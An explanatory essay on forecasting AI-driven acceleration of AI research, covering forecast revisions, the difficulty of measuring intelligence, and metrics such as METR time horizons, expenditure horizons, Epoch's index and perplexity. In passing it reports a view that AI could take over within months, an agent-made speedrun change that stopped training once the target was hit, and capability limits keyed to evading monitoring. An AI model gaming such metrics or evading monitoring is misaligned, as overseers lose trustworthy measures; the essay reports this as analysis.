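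Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas.

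These numbers don't show what share of AI researchers hold each view. Only 14% of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues had looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or whom other participants recommended. Company researchers may differ from academics in their views because they see unpublished models that academics don't, because their careers and often their money depend on rapid progress, or both.

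### Revising a forecast

Forecasters can also compare their predictions with events as they happen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

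The biggest revision came in November, after METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report to calculate that AI's help had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo, who expected rapid progress soonest of the group, had then given an even chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

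To update the model, the modelers discarded every simulation run that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for replacing human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because the runs that fitted both figures were accelerating less sharply.

Discarding runs is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But when fewer than one run in 25 could have matched the evidence, the model itself may be wrong, and the surviving runs have the most extreme combinations of inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

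How far to revise a forecast also depends on how much the forecaster trusts the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast model a 10% chance of being right and a slow one 90%. If a new result had a 40% chance under the fast model and a 4% chance under the slow one, the fast model's probability rises to 53%. If the possibility of measurement error raises the result's chance under the slow model to 10%, the fast model's probability rises only to 31%.

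Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. For instance, they extrapolated recent growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs and in the productivity gains that staff report. Several of these methods use data from the same company over the same short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Others revised their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

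One objection is that the new evidence concerns only part of the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures Project treats the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that surpasses experts in every field as just another milestone of AI research. People who expect a longer wait usually reject that assumption because they think progress in other fields depends on outside factors, such as collecting data about the work done there. METR's evidence about AI research, however strong, can't settle this disagreement.

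In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for the automation of AI research alone, so it isn't directly comparable with Erdil's 2040. A forecaster could accept both dates by assuming AI takes over its own research quickly but then needs more than a decade to learn everything else.

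The forecasts could also differ over the returns to research. Erdil co-wrote the study of computer chess that estimated r at 0.83. If r is that low, the initial boost from automating AI research would fade. If r is 1.2 and experiments don't slow the AI researchers down, a gap of more than a decade is much harder to explain unless other fields need data that AI can't collect quickly.

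## Can intelligence be measured on a scale that a growth model can use?

Applying the equation dA/dt = kA^p requires first choosing what A is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad treats this choice as the first component of any singularity hypothesis, ahead of the claim that growth will accelerate. He examines general intelligence as the quantity. Psychologists have tested people's intelligence for more than a century, but the scores lack a property that the equation requires.

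### Ranks, intervals and ratios

Race results may show who came first, second and third without showing by how much. These numbers are only ranks, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. The Celsius scale has equal intervals, so the step from 10 to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 to 30 °C. But its zero is arbitrary, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Warming from 10 to 20 °C is a rise of 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit and 3.5% in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Length has both equal intervals and a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in feet as well as in metres.

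"Twice as intelligent" and percentage growth rates are meaningful only on a scale like length, where ratios are the same in every unit. Suppose an AI scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, a steady growth rate of 100%. If the scale's zero is arbitrary, a tester may add ten points to every score, which gives 11, 12, 14 and 18. The growth rate now rises from 9% to 17% to 29%, as if progress were accelerating.

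IQ was originally a ratio: testers divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120 (Legg and Hutter, 2007, *Universal Intelligence*). Mental age never made sense for adults, and psychologists have abandoned it. Testers now fit people's results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of the comparison group, not that they are 1.3 times as intelligent as the average.

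On a perfect bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A machine that outperformed everyone would have no position in that population, so its IQ would be undefined. Testers could compare machines with one another instead, but if they reset the average to 100 every year, the average machine would never appear to improve.

### One history, several curves

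Even a measure with a clear meaning can produce very different curves, depending on the scale. Suppose an AI system initially fails every task in a fixed set, and its success rate then rises by 20 percentage points a year. The table shows this history on three scales.

| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 0 |
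| Rating that doubles with every 20 points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1 |
| Average number of attempts per failure | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | Infinite | 2 |

The same events produce a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola. The infinity in the last row is real, but it means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Ord compares such cases to coordinate singularities in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their coordinates.

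Some claims stay true under any change of scale that keeps the systems in the same order. Such a change doesn't affect the date on which a system passed a milestone or the time between two milestones. If raising the success rate from 40% to 60% takes four months with AI tools instead of twelve, progress over that stretch is three times as fast on every such scale. Generation time doesn't change either, because modellers measure it in months rather than in units of intelligence.

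Claims about how much progress happened depend on the scale used to measure it. These include claims that a system improved more this year than last, that returns are diminishing, or that growth is exponential. The acceleration factor has the same weakness, because it compares progress over two different stretches of capability, which requires deciding how large each stretch is.

A singularity survives some changes of measure. Ord shows that if two measures always rise without limit together, as a quantity and its logarithm do, then either both have a singularity at the same date or neither has one. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity may not remain faster than exponential under such a change, since the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. The success rate in the table stays finite when the hyperbola goes to infinity because it cannot exceed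 100%.

A modeller can still use any of these scales, and the predicted dates will be the same whichever is chosen, provided that every equation uses the same one. It is a mistake to estimate p on one scale and draw conclusions about another.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply to people, animals and any possible machine. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

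Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that supplies the observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward, from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in that environment.
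- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. It scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

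The weights favour simple environments to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would count as wrong on an IQ test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

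Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample, though *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that building a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern.

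Even an exact score would be awkward in a growth model. It can't exceed 1, so it can't keep doubling. Progress on complicated tasks also barely changes the score, because those tasks get so little weight. If chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, going from losing every game to playing perfectly directly adds at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score, though learning chess might also help the agent on other tasks.

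The score also depends on the "reference machine" that runs the programs describing the environments, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Changing the machine changes every program's minimum length by no more than a fixed number of bits, because a translator program can convert one language into the other. But even a small difference in length can change the score's weights a lot, since a machine on which chess takes ten fewer bits gives chess 1,024 times as much weight. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the limit on program length is enough for predicting a sequence, since a different machine adds only a limited number of errors, but an agent that has to act has no equivalent guarantee.

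*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that changing the reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. It describes an environment where one first move brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none. The paper constructs a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but a different machine can reduce its score to nearly zero. A suitable machine can also bring the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum.

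These machines are contrived, so the proof doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's expectation that the choice between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which machines are natural. Requiring a short translation into some standard machine doesn't solve this, because somebody has to choose the standard. Rough agreement between sensible machines might be enough for ranking agents, but a growth model needs accurate ratios.

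### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. He also argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data without making it more intelligent. Many researchers in the 1970s thought that chess required the full range of human reasoning, but by the time Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, they had learned little beyond how to build a chess computer.

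Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the original system nor the simplest program that succeeds in training supplies.

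This formula does produce ratios. Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on the same task. If one needs 0.3 units of experience and the other 0.7, the denominators are 0.4 and 0.8, so the faster learner is twice as intelligent on that task.

When a measure combines several tasks, the ratio between two systems' scores depends on how much weight the tester gives each task, and changing the weights can even reverse the systems' order. Suppose one system scores 4 for programming and 1 for spatial puzzles, while another scores 2 for each. If both tasks count equally, the first system leads by an average of 2.5 to 2. If puzzles count three times as much as programming, it trails by 1.75 to 2.

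Chollet accepts this dependence and thinks any measure of intelligence must have it. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which covers running, swimming and climbing but not survival on Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but did worse than a very simple rule when researchers asked them for the longest route. He therefore proposes to compare machines with people, on tasks that matter to people. To make the comparison fair, a test should assume only the basic knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet built the ARC puzzles on this principle.

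His exact definitions share some problems with universal intelligence. They use the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly, and they assume a fixed reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, also raises doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

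The bigger difficulty for a model of AI research is that acquired skill matters too. A system that learned to program from a huge amount of human code might score poorly on Chollet's measure and still write most of a laboratory's software. Its skill would drive the feedback loop, however inefficiently the system had acquired it. Learning efficiency would matter more once AI had to learn research methods that have no human examples.

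### Can a growth model do without intelligence?

Chalmers argues from programming ability to other capacities, such as scientific reasoning, without needing a definition of intelligence. In the formal version, G measures a system's programming ability, and G′ is the highest G of any system it could build. Chalmers assumes that people can build a system with more G than they have and that, from then on, a system with 10% more G than another also has at least 10% more G′. If each generation is 10% better at programming than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as good as the people who built the first.

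Chalmers's condition that percentage gains don't shrink from one generation to the next can hold only on some scales. Suppose successive systems have abilities of 100, 110 and 121, a gain of 10% each time. On a logarithmic scale (base 10) these become 2, 2.041 and 2.083. Each generation now adds the same amount, so the percentage gains shrink and the condition fails, even though the systems are the same. Chalmers concedes that almost any argument of this kind will fail on some rescaled measure, and limits his own to measures that match people's intuitions about intelligence. This limit brings back some of the reliance on a notion of intelligence that he was trying to avoid.

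Ranks alone are enough to repair the argument. Suppose researchers list twenty milestones, ending with a system that designs its successor without help. If every system that passes one milestone can build a system that passes the next, the sequence will reach the end of the list. Its speed can be measured by the months between milestones. This version needs no unit of intelligence, but it can't be used to extrapolate, because the time taken to pass ten milestones can't be used to predict how hard the eleventh will be.

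Chalmers also assumes only a weak link between G and other capacities, such as scientific ability: a large enough increase in G can bring the other capacity to any given level. If G is programming ability and each further step in science takes a millionfold increase in it, the condition still holds, but at 10% growth per generation each step takes 145 generations. Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question and warns that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

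### Counting researchers

Most modellers use something they can count, such as researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI labour that does as much research as one person. This scale has a true zero, and 2,000 researcher-equivalents are twice as much labour as 1,000, so modellers can put the number straight into Jones's equation.

It also gives a doubling of algorithmic efficiency a definite meaning, which is that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Although efficiency is not intelligence, this is a strong reason to prefer it to an abstract intelligence score.

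Tadepalli objected, using the example of first-year students and Alec Radford, that no number of weak researchers equals one excellent one. Whether that is true depends on the work. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An excellent researcher who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of attempts. A weak researcher who gets each step right 90% of the time completes about one attempt in 38,000. It would take roughly 17,000 weak researchers, working separately, to have the same chance of at least one success. With ten steps, it would take only five or six. If the weak researchers can't do one of the steps at all, no number of them is enough.

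But if the researchers can check each step and repeat the ones that fail, a weak researcher needs 111 attempts on average to complete the 100 steps, and an excellent one needs 101. Researcher-equivalents therefore make the most sense for work that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, and the least sense for choosing a research direction, where a mistake may not show for months.

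Doubling the number of copies of an excellent researcher may not double their output either. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, millions of AIs as able as John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one would. Logarithmic returns would eventually fall below those in Jones's equation for any fixed q above zero.

Human researchers could work well as a unit for measuring AI up to the human level but fail as one during an intelligence explosion, when AI surpasses people. If a system has an idea that no group of human researchers would ever have had, no number of people is equivalent to it.

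### Counting computation or hours

Effective compute avoids the comparison with people, but it measures what goes into a system rather than what the system can do. Ord doubts that unlimited effective compute would make today's methods succeed in every field, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Performance might level off where no such check exists. A singularity in effective compute could therefore leave AI below human level at some kinds of work.

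To predict capability, a modeller has to add a curve that converts effective compute into performance. The shape of that curve depends on the scale used for performance, so the modeller still has to choose a unit at this stage.

Human task time, the basis of time horizons, comes closer to measuring what AI can do. Hours have a true zero, but they measure how long a task takes, not how hard it is. Copying a long novel by hand takes longer than solving many hard mathematical problems. A two-hour task doesn't necessarily require twice the ability of a one-hour task.

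Ord compares the time horizon to the average time between failures. The time horizon could become infinite for a system that was perfectly reliable on one narrow class of tasks, even if another system was far better at harder problems or did the same work with much less computation. A problem that no person could solve, however long they worked, would have no human task time.

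## What do today's measures of AI capability show, and where do they fail?

A test with a fixed set of tasks has a maximum score, and AI models now reach it quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. The model enters an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions and must work out the goal by trial and error. At the launch, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By late July Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

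### What a full score does to a trend line

Once a model scores 100% on a test, the test can't measure further improvement. Progress will appear to stop unless modellers switch to a new test, and then they have to work out how its scores compare with scores on the old one. Tests also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale, where two that both score near zero may differ greatly in ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from the bottom of the scale to the top in about eight months.

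Even the scores in between don't give a clear trend. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November. The best standard score rose by about 29 percentage points between March and July and by 49 points between July and November, which looks like acceleration. But if the scores are treated as success rates, progress appears to slow, because the odds of success rose at least 43-fold in the first period and only about 9-fold in the second.

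One way to remove the ceiling is to count "nines" of reliability, so that 90% counts as 1, 99% as 2 and 99.9% as 3. METR (2026) includes this scale in a review of capability measures because going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. But telling 99% from 99.9% takes thousands of trials, and a few faulty questions can ruin the comparison. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 43.9% to about 90%, close to its practical ceiling of about 93%.

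### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons were meant to solve this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If nobody has a reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
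2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. Suppose h is two hours and s is 1. The agent then has a 67% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only half an hour.

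The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also have much more or less than a 50% chance of completing a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

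METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored by a computer. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times are also closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

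### Doubling times and the top of the range

Using its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, METR found that horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (a 3.6-fold increase per year) and every 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold). *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same release, puts the latest pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. At these rates, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) in about 22, 15 and 12 months, respectively.

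The later rate is clearly faster, but a single increase in the growth rate isn't the same as continuing acceleration. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth in that period, but it is little evidence about 2026, when AI was doing much more of the research.

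The trend has also become harder to extend. People needed eight hours or less for most of the original tasks, so METR added longer ones for version 1.1. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new set was "nearly saturated" by February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

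That interval covers 2.7 doublings, almost a year of progress at the rate since 2023. A forecaster can't tell from such a measurement whether the model was on the trend, well above it or slightly below it.

The uncertainty grows because a very capable agent fails too few tasks. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of the longest tasks available, which take people 16 hours. We then have to extrapolate its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, from the fitted curve. If the curve's steepness s is 1, the horizon is 64 hours, but if s is 0.7, it is 116 hours. Easier tasks provide some evidence about the steepness, but only if the curve keeps the same shape for tasks much longer than any in the set.

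Having too few tasks was also a problem at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its models' measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. To fix this, METR would need many more long tasks, and it has to pay people to spend days on each one.

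An agent's horizon also depends on how much computing it may use, and many agents keep improving when they are allowed more. In one set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Without the cap, the agents succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon.

### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) introduced a measure with an explicit budget, called the expenditure horizon. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. If A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and H(x) is the human score for the same spending, the horizon is the largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x). The budget can include experiments as well as wages or the cost of running the model.

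Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1% improvement in a program. An agent improves it by 1% for $500 and then finds nothing more. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because people with that budget would match it, and it saves $2,000 over hiring them. If the agent had needed $2,000 for that 1%, its horizon would be the same, but it would save only $500. The horizon mostly reflects how much an agent can improve the program before it runs out of ideas, and much less what the improvement costs.

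METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which its agents quickly ran out of easy improvements. Contestants compete to train a small language model faster, and they had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR ran six models, spending up to $10,000 over five days on a single run, and then retested every apparent improvement. Those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, so the two models' horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

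Retesting made a large difference. The contest's maintainer then reviewed the two best models' changes that survived retesting and found about 70% good enough to accept, though these accounted for only 50–60% of the gain in speed. Most involved adjusting settings. The maintainer rejected some as too brittle, including one that kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the model reached the target.

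The dollar figures depend heavily on what METR assumes about people. METR based its estimate of $2,500 per 1% mainly on interviews with two contributors and also tried a lower and a higher figure.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost tenfold raises the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The true cost could easily be above $2,500, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That is almost a third of the 1,650 hours METR estimated for everyone's work on the contest over two years.

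The expenditure horizon is more useful than a time horizon to an AI company deciding whether to spend its next dollar on people or agents. But it applies only where progress can be expressed as a number that people can check cheaply. It also has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated. Modellers would therefore lose the measure just when they most wanted to track acceleration. They could still use the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result, provided that people could achieve that result at all.

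### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids human times altogether. It uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had answered different questions. For each model and benchmark, the formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores. If C equals D, the model should score 50%.

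On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.11, models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 should score about 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Each ten-point increase in capability triples the odds of a correct answer, but the gain in percentage points shrinks near the top. This is why the index can keep rising after individual benchmarks have levelled off.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that a model can be scored on any subset of benchmarks, as long as the tests given to different models overlap. Suppose model A scores 25% and model B scores 75% on an old test, while B scores 25% and model C scores 75% on a harder one. If a is 0.11 for both tests, B is 20 ECI points ahead of A and C is 20 ahead of B, so C leads A by 40 points although they have no test in common.

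The method is weakest where it links the tests. If a is really 0.22 for the harder test, C is only ten points ahead of B, and recent progress was half as fast as it seemed. To estimate a, Epoch needs several models that get middling scores on the new test and whose distances from one another are known from older tests. When models improve quickly, there may be few of these, because older models score near zero on the new test and newer ones score near 100% on the old one.

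The scale is partly a convention. Epoch sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Each point corresponds to roughly 17% more effective compute, based on Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling. But a modeller could stretch the top of the scale and adjust the S-shaped formula to match without changing any predicted test score.

Changing the tests also changes which abilities are measured. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, starting around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, where a single straight line fitted the data best. In WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests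 that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration in the other measures may reflect what companies chose to train for, and a new index of different tests might show less acceleration.

### Equal scores, unequal work

A single score can't show that two models are good at different things. In November 2026 Epoch tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on the index.

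The models' weaknesses were in skills that automatically scored benchmarks rarely cover. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

One organisation's tasks aren't enough to establish which model is better at work in general. The index might still predict the average performance of many models across many jobs. But a forecaster can't use a new model's index score to work out how much it will help with research, and a 17-point gap between nearly equal models is large compared with the differences between successive models.

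### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence a model gains in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. He therefore proposes that companies track how well their models predict text they haven't seen and use the results to set shared safety standards.

The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

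According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured its models' loss on private code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The typical probability that the models gave the right token therefore rose from about 37% to 40%, then to 47%, and would be about 50% in the range where OpenAI expects those abilities.

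Loss has advantages over benchmarks. Nobody has to write new questions when models improve, and private text can't easily leak into the training data. Loss does have a floor, since no model can predict every token perfectly, but nobody knows exactly where the floor is.

OpenAI's data also show the recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain analysed with Cunningham. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.07, roughly the distance from 0.76 to the range OpenAI describes, would take more than three years at the old rate and five and a half months at the new one. However, the data cover only 13 models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI made the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the set of test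 text was small.

The same data also show that loss can miss major progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning. AI learned to solve long, hard problems in those years, but would seem to have stagnated if judged by loss alone.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most important is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The table shows some of his examples, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, as listed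 in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of these models but ranks only third on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the loss by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test, without changing what the finished model can do. He thinks a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

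Companies can't directly compare their losses either, because each one tests its models on its own code. Even if they used the same code, they would have to agree on how to divide it into tokens. If one model splits a file into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 120 tokens with an average loss of 0.75, both have a total loss of 90 and predict the file equally well. The slope of a company's loss curve is more informative than its level, as long as the company keeps its test the same.

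Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for them, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

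The proposal is now part of a wider discussion about slowing down. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, want companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Kaplan wants those limits to be based on a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

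## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Kaplan wants limits on AI to depend partly on how much it is speeding up AI research. That can mean researcher uplift, which is how much more productive AI makes researchers, or the acceleration factor, which is how much faster capability grows as a result. The two can differ greatly. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive while the supply of chips for experiments grows as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve twice as fast, because the square root of four is two. If algorithms account for half of the growth in capability, and larger training runs for the other half, capability grows only 1.5 times as fast.

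### Timing developers and asking them

METR's first trial of whether AI speeds up work used tools that are now long out of date, but it is still the best evidence of how badly people can misjudge their own speed. Between February and June 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

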